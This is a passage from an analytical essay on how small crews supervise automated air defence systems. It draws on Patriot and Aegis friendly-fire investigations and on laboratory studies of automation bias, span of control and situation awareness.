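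The number of batteries under one post fell over the same period. Missile Master could direct 24 and Missile Monitor more than 30, whereas a Patriot battalion normally has six. The U.S. Army's *Japan Patriot battalion fields first operational dismounted Patriot Information Coordination Central* describes a battalion on Okinawa with four. In Mönch's *2018 AUSA Global Force Symposium & Exposition End-of-Day Report* (2018), a Raytheon manager said that the Army was sometimes sending one, two or three batteries abroad, and that each of them needed a battalion-level post to connect it to the other services. Raytheon makes these posts and had an interest in saying so. But if he was right, a post that could direct six batteries was often directing one, and better software in the post would not have increased its span, because the limits were where the batteries were and which units could communicate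 with each other.

The number of missiles did grow. A battery has eight launchers. Each carries four of the older PAC-2 missiles, for 32 in the battery, or can carry 16 of the smaller PAC-3s, for 128. Two people in a battalion post with six batteries could therefore have 768 missiles under them instead of 192. This increase came from fitting more missiles on each launcher, not from automation, and it does not mean that the crew can handle more targets at once.

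These figures don't form a consistent before-and-after series, because the posts sit at different levels of command and direct different weapons, and the sources count consoles in one case and people in another. Total headcounts don't help much either. In 1948 the National Guard planned for 77,822 men in 809 anti-aircraft units, or about 96 per unit. For the later Nike force, Moeller counts nearly 45,000 soldiers at more than 240 sites, or a little under 190 per site. The difference doesn't show that missiles and computers doubled the people needed per unit, because a gun unit defended a much smaller area and many of the planned units never reached full strength.

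The evidence supports the narrower claim that automation removed most of the human work of making and passing tracks and allowed very few people to staff the post that directs a battalion's fire. Automation did not steadily increase the number of units under one post. Nobody measured how accurately the crews of Missile Master and Patriot dealt with equivalent raids, so we cannot tell from the figures whether the smaller crew did the job as well.

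### Where the work went

The Nike figures suggest that some of the operators missing from the consoles were working elsewhere in the system. At just under 190 soldiers per site, 24 batteries would have had about 4,500 people, all stationed at the other end of the data links from Missile Master's 16 consoles. Software that eliminated half of those consoles would have reduced the force by less than 0.2%.

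Patriot's command post also needs a good deal of support. The U.S. Army describes generators for the post and its communications relays, and antenna masts about 100 feet high. Each battery needs two 150-kilowatt diesel generators to run its radar and control station, and each launcher has its own generator. A communications platoon keeps the battalion's links working, and a separate maintenance company supports the battalion. Five different digital links connect the battalion to batteries, neighbours, aircraft and higher headquarters.

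Even with all those links, the Army kept people talking to each other about identification and engagement, the two steps where a mistake is most likely to kill the wrong people. It normally dedicates three circuits between a brigade and a battalion to the air battle. One carries data automatically. The tactical directors use the second to discuss identification, and their assistants use the third for engagements.

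Newer equipment can also reduce the work that automation creates. The Army replaced Missile Master with a mobile system, later called Missile Mentor, that fitted its command post into two trailers and did not need air conditioning. A later edition of *Air Defense Artillery Control Systems* credits it with lower running costs, simpler maintenance and more tracks than the older systems. The amount of work that automation creates therefore depends a lot on how mature and reliable the technology is.

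Headcounts don't show how the operators' work changed. Hawley calls work on the loop "supervisory control" and argues that people are very poor at it. Operators have less to do from moment to moment but more components to watch, and they need a deep understanding of the software to know when it is wrong. Automation often increases the training an operator needs, but the Army gave its Patriot crews less. Software updates also require more training. Hawley reports that in operational tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

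*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a catalogue of 28 air defence systems from around the world, finds that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took on more tasks. It calls the resulting role "minimal but impossibly complex". The catalogue is qualitative, so it can't show how much better or worse supervision became. Bode and Watts also want international law to require meaningful human control of weapons, but their finding fits the experience of Hawley, who worked inside the Army and did not share their aim of a treaty.

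### IBCS and the unbundled battery

In a traditional Patriot battery, the launchers depend on the battery's own radar and control station. If an attacker destroys the radar, eight loaded launchers are of little use. IBCS, the Army's Integrated Battle Command System, connects sensors and launchers through a network, so that one unit's radar can support a shot by another unit's launcher.

The separation creates many more possible pairings of radar and launcher. A battalion with six radars and 48 launchers has 48 pairings if each launcher can work only with its own battery's radar, and 288 if any radar can support any launcher. Terrain, range and missile type would rule out many of these, but nobody could compare the rest by eye during a raid. IBCS therefore needs automation just to make its flexibility usable, and part of any gain in the crew's capacity will go towards managing options that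 did not exist before.

The network could still widen span in a way that Patriot did not. If a single operations centre can reach all of the launchers in an area, it could technically control those of more than one battalion. Commanders may not want it to. RUSI's study of British air defence calls for command from several small cells that can pack up and move quickly, with no single point of failure. An enemy who finds the one post that directs everything will attack it, so command is more likely to survive if it is spread across several posts, each with a competent crew. Some of the operators that the network saves per engagement may be needed to staff the extra posts.

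The Army has begun to treat IBCS as the successor to Patriot's command posts. When it gave Ukraine a portable version of the Patriot battalion post from its own stocks, it needed an IBCS operations centre and the associated workspace as replacements, according to Defense Archives' *Ukraine receives new PATRIOT communications system from US Army*. This is a one-for-one replacement, with no increase in span yet. The exchange does not show how many people staff an IBCS centre in 2026, or how many batteries they can direct under pressure. Those two numbers, along with error rates from a raid that an older Patriot crew had also faced, would allow a comparison that has not been possible in seventy years of deployed systems.

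## What shoot-down investigations found

Because error rates from ordinary operations are unavailable, the most detailed public evidence on how small crews supervise automated air defences comes from investigations of their worst mistakes. Investigators can reconstruct what was on the screens, who gave which order and what the crew believed, but they rarely publish all of it. The U.S. Army's boards of inquiry into two Patriot shoot-downs in 2003 wrote classified reports, so outsiders depend heavily on Hawley, whose team at the Army Research Laboratory read the boards' documents and interviewed people who knew the units.

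### Two aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's own signal. The rules allowed the battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and it destroyed the aircraft. The time available for the decision was less than ten seconds, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

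Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any more missiles were fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so the computer could still select targets but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This added a human step to a system that otherwise ran with people on the loop, but the command that now permitted firing sounded like an instruction to prepare equipment.

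The second shoot-down happened under this arrangement. The system reported a ballistic missile where there was none, an error that Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference with radar. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

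The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker was searching for a ballistic missile but found a U.S. Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. Three airmen died in the two shoot-downs.

In his 2007 report, Hawley describes the second error more simply, as a misclassification of the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The two versions call for different remedies. A crew could catch a wrong label on a real aircraft by finding out whose aircraft it was, but a false track has no aircraft to identify, so the crew would have had to suspect the radar picture itself.

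The order also shows a risk of wide supervisory span. When a director can address every battery at once, a single order can arm them all, so he needs to know what mode each battery is in before giving it.

U.S. Patriot units fought 11 engagements in the combat phase of the war, and two of them, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. The other nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, the targets for which automatic fire is easiest to justify. Two in 11 is a terrible result for a weapon that fired so seldom, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. Even if they had been independent, the result would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 18% is also not the chance that Patriot would fire on a friendly aircraft within range, because it leaves out every aircraft that flew past safely.

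Public accounts disagree about whether a person approved either shot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and that a person confirmed an engagement of a wrongly identified track. This conflicts with Hawley's account of the F/A-18, and he also implies that the batteries were in automatic mode when they shot down the Tornado. If the CSET study is right about either aircraft, having a person in the loop did not prevent the mistake. The classified reports presumably settle the question.

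### Vigilance, training and blame

Major General Michael Vane, who was in charge of Army air defence at Fort Bliss, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment.

This is a different problem from overload. With 11 engagements in the whole combat phase, the average load on the crews must have been light, so a span of control calculated from workload alone would have looked safe. In the raid worked through earlier, a supervisor had ten seconds for each veto because 30 engagements began within five minutes. The crew that faced the Tornado had less time than that for a single decision, after hours of almost no activity.

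Hawley's team traced the problem to decisions others had made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without testing whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. The Army's overconfidence after the 1991 Gulf War shaped a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system "without question". The shortened training concentrated on routine drills, and the Army often put less experienced soldiers in key battery and battalion positions. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that the training standard was too low for such a lethal weapon.

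The team's explanation is plausible, but it is a historical account rather than a test of causes. Vane had already told the researchers that he saw a lack of vigilance and "absolute trust in automation". He asked them to explain how air defence had got into that position, rather than reconstruct the incidents again, and their answer emphasised the same two failings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, lent the explanation some support a month later by making similar recommendations. It wanted operators to have more control over engagements and to train on confusing scenarios with unexpected events.

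The Army's board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It found that enough evidence was available after the launch for him to abort the missile in flight. Hawley objects that this is hindsight bias, and that the crews in both incidents did what their training and commanders had taught them.

Hawley has a point about fairness, because the director believed he was looking at a ballistic missile, and aborting the interceptor would have let a real one through. The board could also be right that the contrary evidence was there, but a crew with that training was unlikely to use it. A veto that the crew is unlikely to use adds little to the crew's real span of control.

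The mistakes also led the Air Force, after the second shoot-down, to bar Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missile engagements are often too short for crews to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. A crew's span in practice therefore depends partly on its record, since commanders can withdraw authority they have delegated.

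The Army later replaced the standby procedure. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the replacement, a control called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It has the same effect as standby, but the crew no longer has to use launcher readiness as a substitute for permission.

The Army also tried adding people by testing a fire coordination centre inside the Patriot battalion command post, similar in concept to an Aegis ship's combat information centre. Hawley reads this as an implicit admission that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements. On this reading, the crew was too small, even though its small size looks like automation's main achievement when one counts consoles.

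Friendly-fire incidents, dropped tracks and lost network connections were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 operational test, even with the added centre and new software. The unit had not reached its training objectives beforehand, so the test was not a fair trial of the new centre. But Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the Army's standard provided, and the Pentagon's chief tester said much the same after a later test. According to Armed Forces Journal, operators need several years of full-time work just to become competent, but the Army tends to move them on before then.

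### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley uses an existing phrase, the "dangerous middle ground", for systems between manual control and full, reliable automation. The machine can do nearly all of the work but still needs a person at a few critical points. That person, who has had little to do until then, is badly placed to step in. Hawley expected air defence to stay in this middle ground for the foreseeable future.

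Better software can reduce the errors that get through even if it makes the crew worse at catching them, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that software mislabels one track in 100 and an alert crew catches nine out of ten mistakes. One track in 1,000 then keeps a wrong label. If better software mislabels only one track in 10,000, but the crew sees errors so rarely that it stops catching any, one track in 10,000 keeps a wrong label, a tenth as many as before.

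A commander may still count the crew as a safeguard, and so let the system fire in crowded airspace where he would otherwise have forbidden it. If the system then encounters a type of aircraft or interference that its software handles badly, its error rate can jump while the crew can still catch almost none of the errors.

The phrase is less useful for deciding which systems to worry about, because almost every air defence system with both software and a crew is somewhere in the middle ground. Hawley also points to organisations that work reliably in complex, unpredictable settings, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks, and says Patriot units did not meet that standard. If some organisations can manage the middle ground, automation alone does not determine how dangerous the middle ground is.

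### When the system was right

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of the U.S. Navy cruiser *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

The crew was under extreme stress. *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian vessels at the same time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before. People who expect an attack can interpret an ambiguous contact as an attacker, and the crew did so even though their own system's data contradicted that interpretation.

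Telling operators to be more sceptical of automation is not enough. More scepticism might have saved the Tornado, but the crew that shot down Flight 655 would probably not have fired if it had relied more on its computer. Operators need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, and they need time to check its output against another source.

### *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The cruiser *Gettysburg* also carries Aegis. In December 2024 it was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships with drones and missiles. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected safely. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

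The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* give detailed accounts of it that begin well before the launch.

*Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, and the carrier's air wing did not send its air defence briefing to every unit involved. After the strikes began at about 5 p.m., Link 16, the data network that shares tracks between ships and aircraft, failed for roughly three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised the captain of *Gettysburg*, who called his superiors to voice his concern.

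Link 16 was working again by shortly after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots, so the outage alone does not explain them. The equipment that interrogates aircraft transponders had also been faulty for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the ship's combat information centre as the jets were coming back, and that the new operators did not know about the fault. An aircraft that did not appear to answer would therefore have looked suspicious to them, even though the fault was in the ship's own equipment.

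Other sources of information were also less reliable than usual. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was having problems with its radar. The watch believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the ship then identified the first as an anti-ship cruise missile, like those the Houthis had been firing.

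Others in the strike group had information that could have identified the jets as friendly. At 11:25 p.m. the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had taken for a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain had the authority to order a ceasefire but did not do so for almost five minutes. *Gettysburg* had launched both missiles within about a minute of each other, so the order came too late for the first two jets. It could still protect a third, which the ship had targeted but not fired on.

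Investigators held the ship's captain responsible. They found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information he had, that he had "low situational awareness", and that his team could not help him regain awareness. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the mistake. The admiral in charge of U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote that he had failed to assess the group's total risk.

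The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It does not mention equipment. Yet naval officers told TWZ and other reporters that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting problems with Aegis.

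Both press accounts describe the captain, not Aegis, deciding to fire. The failure came earlier, when the crew was trying to identify the aircraft. Information was missing on *Gettysburg* and nobody on watch knew why, whereas in the Patriot cases the software presented a wrong identification as certain.

This bears on whether linking and automating a defence widens span. Data links and automatic identification let one ship protect a whole carrier group. When they degrade, the captain has the same aircraft and missiles to judge but less information about each, so each judgement takes longer or gets worse. A crew sized for working systems may then be too small.

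### Kuwait, March 2026

Three U.S. Air Force F-15Es crashed in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, Eastern time, during the American campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down the jets during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to Schogol's *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident*. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* reports that Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

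*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the U.S. Congressional Research Service still counts all three F-15Es as losses to friendly fire. But no final investigation had publicly explained the cause by late September 2026.

"Air defences" can mean a missile battery or a fighter aircraft. If a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles, the case reveals little about how a ground crew supervises automated weapons. If a battery fired them, any lesson about automation would depend on which mode the crew was using, what the screens showed and whether the identification equipment worked. Until investigators publish that information, the incident shows that friendly aircraft are still at serious risk in a crowded sky, but it is weak evidence about automation and no evidence about AI.

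### The shots that nobody investigates

Boards of inquiry meet when a crew destroys the wrong aircraft, but usually not when an operator stops a bad engagement. If the Patriot crews of 2003 had stopped 18 wrong shots in addition to the two published accidents, their supervision would have caught 90% of the mistakes, compared with 0% if they had stopped none. The two accidents would look the same in either case.

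There is no public record of each engagement that Patriot or Aegis crews rejected and whether they were right to do so, or of the real threats they let through because they distrusted a correct warning. Researchers would need this information to estimate how well supervision works.

Investigations also cannot show whether automation increased the total number of mistakes, because they cannot establish what a crew without automatic classification would have done. Such a crew might have taken longer over the Tornado and recognised it. It might also have missed some of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged successfully, or made a different identification error.

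Operational tests could provide better evidence than the wartime cases, because testers know which aircraft are friendly and can repeat the same raid with different crews. The 2006 Patriot test came closer to these conditions than any of the wartime cases did. But Hawley doesn't report how many errors occurred in the test, and the test didn't include a manual crew for comparison.

### Similar functions, different services

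Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis to find out how much organisations influence the way people use automation. On paper, the two systems have similar functions, from identifying tracks manually to firing automatically.

The Army and the Navy used these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that identification equipment may be faulty and advises getting as many air units as possible to look at a contact that does not respond.

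Under the same manual, the crew must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct response does not come. So even a navy that taught its sailors to doubt the equipment gave them a dangerous rule for when they could not check it. Public accounts do not establish that this rule was in force on *Gettysburg* 33 years later, but the ship's watch faced much the same situation.

The comparison supports the idea that organisations shape the kind of mistake a crew makes. Army crews had learned to accept the system's output, while the *Vincennes* crew, from a service that put human judgment ahead of automation, overrode correct data. The comparison does not establish that organisation matters more than technology.

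Aegis and Patriot differ in several ways. In the CSET comparison, Aegis has separate sets of rules for interrogating aircraft, identifying tracks and removing false tracks from the display, and a crew can turn on each set separately. Patriot has one automatic identification mode. The finer control is itself a technical advantage. Patriot crews also worked in pairs on land, mostly against ballistic missiles, whereas an Aegis ship has a room full of people and different targets. Any of these differences could affect the results.

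The comparison also has no error rates. Both services have shot down aircraft they should have protected, and nobody has published how many engagements or close calls each had. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches carry risks. A better test would compare units that operate the same version of Patriot with different training, crew sizes and rules.

The Navy's approach needs more people, since several sailors may work on a track that a Patriot crew would leave to the computer. The Army moved in the same direction when it added people to its battalion post. If safe supervision needs that many people, automation could not safely reduce crews by nearly as much as it appeared to. *Gettysburg* had the larger crew and still fired, because its extra people were working from the same faulty picture. More operators make a mistaken shot less likely only if at least one of them has a different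 source of information and enough standing to stop it.

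## What laboratory experiments found about supervising automation

Unlike boards of inquiry, experimenters can count the mistakes a crew catches as well as the ones it misses.

### Nine people against five

The U.S. Navy came closest to testing whether a smaller air defence crew can do the work of a larger one. It wanted a new class of warship, DD 21, to sail with 95 people instead of 350, which meant a smaller crew in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs combat. *Measuring the Impact of Advanced Technology on Manning Combat Information Centers* (Martin, Campbell and Cannon-Bowers) cites an estimate that removing 23 combat-systems posts from each of 32 ships would save $1.3 billion over 35 years. The project aimed to show that an air defence crew half the size of an Aegis crew could succeed if engineers designed the room around the people in it.

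Navy researchers built a console for this purpose, the Multimodal Watchstation. Its basic version used colour to show each track's identity and let operators perform most tasks with the same few steps. The enhanced version also listed pending tasks and drafted reports and orders, so the operator mostly had to review and send them.

*Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations* (Osga, 2003) describes the team test. Eight crews of nine used standard Aegis equipment, six crews of five used the basic watchstation, and two crews of five used the enhanced version. The scenario was quiet in the first half and busier in the second. Role players in another room spoke over the radio as aircraft and other ships. The crews had to report new tracks, identify unknown aircraft, warn off aircraft from a threatening country and defend themselves.

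One aircraft, track 132, showed signs that it might be hostile for several minutes before it attacked. Only one of the eight standard crews detected the important changes in its movement, and only two questioned or warned it. All eight smaller crews detected the changes and questioned or warned the aircraft. Seven of the standard crews still defended themselves at the last moment by engaging the anti-ship missile after the aircraft attacked. The smaller crews also missed fewer reports of new tracks, and their results varied less between crews.

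If both kinds of crew had been equally likely to warn the aircraft, chance would produce a split this lopsided in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. But the scenario had 25 critical events, and Osga may have picked this one because it was striking. The standard crews' results varied so much overall that, by the Navy's calculation, a proper statistical test would have needed more than 20 teams.

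Besides differing in size and equipment, the two groups were tested about a year apart and in different settings. The standard crews worked aboard ships in port or at training sites ashore, while the smaller crews worked in a laboratory after six to eight hours of training on the new consoles. Expert observers judged that the smaller crews were not overloaded, but the observers knew which kind of crew they were watching.

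These problems make it hard to say how much better the smaller crews were, but only a large bias could hide a serious loss of performance after a cut from nine people to five. The average member of a five-person crew had 80% more of the air picture to cover, so this is good evidence that supervisory span can grow without the crew doing worse. The RUSI guide's claim depends on this, and the figures for Missile Master and Patriot could not show it.

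The experiment is weaker evidence that automation caused the improvement. Six of the eight smaller crews used the basic version, which lacked some of the decision aids, and all six responded correctly to track 132. Much of the improvement may have come from clearer screens and simpler procedures. Osga thinks the enhanced version helped further but had too little data to be sure. The published results include no condition in which the software drafted a wrong report or warning, so they do not show whether a crew of five would catch a mistake that a crew of nine might have caught.

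### How many at once

Experiments on how many machines one person can supervise found larger spans, but the tasks were less like air defence. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared studies in which one person supervised simulated drones, missiles or airliners. For each study, they took the highest number of machines that operators controlled effectively and estimated how much of the work the software did.

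| What one person supervised | Who navigated | Who made the mission decisions | Highest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, no extra aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with autopilot | Software, with approval | Operator | 2 |
| Drones under approval or veto control | Software, with approval or veto | Software proposed, operator approved | 4 |
| Armed drones that proposed their own targets | Software, with approval | Software proposed, operator approved | 4 |
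| Armed drones attacking air defences | Software, with approval | Software offered one or more options | 5 |
| Munitions that search for targets | Software alone | Software, with approval or veto | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Software, with veto | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles in flight | Software alone | Software proposed, operator approved | 12 |

None of these operators had to keep an aircraft in stable flight, and in the studies with the most vehicles per operator, software also did much or all of the navigation. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out that the missiles and search munitions fly fast and don't come back, which leaves little time or fuel for a person to intervene. An operator can supervise more of them partly because each needs less supervision.

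Most of the automation in these studies would do little for an air defence crew. A Patriot crew does not steer the incoming missiles, so automating navigation saves it no work. The mission decisions are closest to what the crew does, but in most of these studies the operator still approved them one at a time.

The figure of 12 comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain on the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can retarget in flight. It may not be a stable limit. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) gave 42 University of Virginia students 8, 12 or 16 missiles, partly to check earlier findings about how the number of missiles affects performance, but could not confirm the earlier estimates. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) reports a series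 of experiments with 42 Navy participants in which workload rose and performance fell as the number of missiles increased.

If performance declines as the number grows, the maximum span depends on how much decline a commander will accept. In most of the studies in the table, expert observers judged whether the operators had done well enough. One team used an explicit measure for the drones attacking air defences, which penalised fuel use, missed targets and delays. Its model predicted that performance would be best at two to four drones per person and significantly worse beyond about five. Two to four is far below the 250 vehicles per infantry team that DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed for, although OFFSET's vehicles were meant to operate as a swarm and not as separate aircraft.

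### Approval or veto

Results also conflict on whether operators should approve each action or only veto bad ones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues review experiments in which Ruff's team had people control up to four drones, and approval produced better performance, better awareness of the situation and more trust than veto control did. Cummings and Mitchell, however, found that veto control can improve performance when one person schedules and carries out tasks for several drones.

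Both results could be right. An operator with a few drones has time to approve every action, and doing so keeps the operator familiar with what each drone is doing. With many drones there isn't time for that, and letting the automation act unless the operator vetoes it may be the only way to keep up. Ruff's team tested no more than four drones, so their result is weak evidence about what a crew should do with 30 tracks.

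Ruff's result also suggests that some of the work veto control removes is useful. Operators learn about the situation when they approve an action, and they may need that knowledge to judge the next one.

### When the recommendation is wrong

An approval step protects against bad recommendations only if the operator checks them. Dunlap tested operators with four, six and eight armed drones that proposed targets and routes. Operators could accept a proposal, reject it or submit an alternative. The proposals were usually correct, and operators got into the habit of accepting them. At the higher levels of automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets. Dunlap's final design limited each operator to four drones.

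These operators were in the loop, but they consented routinely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Dunlap's result therefore supports the suspicion that the label "hostile" may settle the decision before anyone approves a shot. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite other laboratory work by Cummings in which people tended to approve computer recommendations even though the system was unreliable.

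Operators can also trust automation too little. When Ruff's team made the automation less reliable, performance fell, partly because operators lost trust in it. They lost more trust when they had more drones to supervise, so the operators who most needed help were the most likely to stop using it. An operator who rejects a correct proposal gains nothing from the automation and may lose the time spent reading the proposal.

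Better reliability solves only part of the problem of supervising automation. Dixon and Wickens compared perfectly reliable automation with a less reliable version and found that the reliable version reduced workload and let one person control more than one drone, but performance still fell as workload rose.

Dixon's experiments also suggest why designers prefer software that does a task to software that only provides information. Alert sounds improved the operator's performance on the tasks they announced but not on others. When software took over a task completely, the operator also did better at the remaining tasks. Automating a task therefore increases span more than alerting the operator to it does. But an operator who hears an alert still has to look at the problem, while one who receives a finished answer can accept it without checking.

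### Why supervisors miss mistakes

Psychologists use the term situation awareness for three connected abilities: noticing what is in the environment, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An operator who plots an aircraft by hand has to notice that it has turned and descended. A supervisor who sees only the label "unknown, low priority" can miss the change and so fail to predict the attack. The standard crews in the Navy test had most of their trouble with track 132 in noticing what it was doing, which left them little chance of understanding it or predicting what would happen next.

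People can lose situation awareness when they have too much to do and several tasks compete for their attention, or when they have too little to do and become bored and complacent. Automation can produce both conditions in one watch because, as Martin and colleagues warn, it removes the routine work but leaves people to handle the hard cases and find any software faults.

Martin and colleagues assumed that machines could not match people at the harder parts of the job. That assumption is weaker for current AI, but the cases AI leaves for the crew might be ones that neither the crew nor the software has seen before.

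Falling vigilance is a separate problem. An operator who understands the display may still stop looking closely after hours in which every check has confirmed the software's answer. Checking then seems pointless, so the operator does it faster or skips it. This is consistent with what happened in Dunlap's experiment and with the culture Hawley described in the Patriot units of 2003.

Trust causes a different problem, because people tend to judge a system by how often it is right overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software identifies 94 of 95 ordinary tracks correctly but only two of five unusual ones. It is right 96% of the time overall, and an operator may reasonably come to trust it that much. But it is right on only 40% of the unusual tracks, where the crew's judgement matters most. An operator needs to know which tracks are unusual, and cannot learn that from the overall success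 rate.

Operators also do not always attend to the most urgent task first, although workload calculations assume they do. In the Tomahawk experiments, Cummings sent participants questions through a chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. The answers were meant to measure situation awareness, and the response times to measure workload. The instructors repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles was the most important task and answering questions the least. Many still answered every question before dealing with an urgent missile.

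Cummings counted people as fixated on the chat if they were still answering a message ten seconds after a notice to redirect a missile. These people scored lower on the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The correlation was modest (−0.29), so fixation accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Cummings had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is suggestive at best. Still, it points to a drawback of linking command posts that a count of tracks per operator would miss. Every new link brings messages, and an operator may answer them before attending to a track.

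The same experiments show how difficult situation awareness is to measure. Participants' answers were about equally accurate at different workloads. They may have known what was happening even when busy, but Cummings suspects that the questions were not sensitive enough, or that the chat window itself distracted some people from the situation they were supposed to follow.

### Which remedies have worked

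Better displays have the strongest support. The basic watchstation had relatively few decision aids, and its crews still noticed track 132. Jones and Guerlain found that a decision matrix, a table that shows which missiles can reach which targets, helped their students choose. Such displays let one person compare more things while keeping the evidence visible. They can still mislead if the data behind them are wrong, as they were on *Gettysburg*. A screen that shows operators which task to do next may also leave them with a poorer sense of the whole battle.

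There is less direct evidence for training than its popularity as a recommendation suggests. The smaller Navy crews learned the watchstation in less than a day, but they already knew air defence. Osga detected no difference between crews who had served together on a ship and crews made up of trainers and instructors, although with so few crews only a large difference would have shown. The experiment indicates that experts can learn a well-designed console quickly, but it did not test whether training makes people better at catching the software's mistakes. The chat experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does, since repeated instructions did not keep people on their main task. Practice with software that sometimes fails might work better than instructions, but neither experiment compared the two.

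A third proposal is adaptive automation, in which the software takes on more work when the operator is struggling and returns it when the operator has time. This could address both overload and boredom. Early results looked promising, but they did not show whether operators benefited from getting help at the right moment or from paying more attention because something had changed.

In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) tested whether the timing of automated help is what matters by dividing people into two groups. The level of automation changed in response to performance for one group, and after a set time regardless of performance for the other. The two groups did not perform significantly differently, which casts doubt on the importance of timing.

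The result does not rule out adaptive automation. The level of automation changed more often in the group whose help depended on performance, and the extra changes might have cancelled out some of the benefit of better timing. Ruff and colleagues recommend pairing people across the two groups so that each person in the timed group gets the same sequence of changes as their partner. Even if that experiment showed a benefit, air defence software would have to hand tracks back to a person during a raid, and the person would need time to understand them.

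Software could also control interruptions. Cummings proposes an assistant that holds back less important messages until the operator has finished a task, and cites experiments on ordinary computer work in which delaying messages reduced the disruption they caused. In a command post, the assistant would have to identify the less important messages without ever delaying a call from friendly forces to stop firing on them, so the crew would have to supervise the assistant as well.

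### From the laboratory to a crew under attack

Experiments with students can answer some questions about trained crews. If a clearer table helps students compare 12 missiles, it will probably help sailors too, because both have limited attention and memory. But the number of missiles a student can manage after a short introduction is a poor guide to how many an experienced crew can manage. Trained operators recognise patterns that students have to work out, so experiments with students may underestimate the limit.

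Short sessions probably bias the results in the other direction. Rested participants who know that researchers are watching will usually pay attention for an hour or two. Osga's workload ratings end an hour and three-quarters into the scenario. The Patriot crews of 2003 had to stay alert through long periods in which nothing happened, and they knew that a missed missile could kill them.

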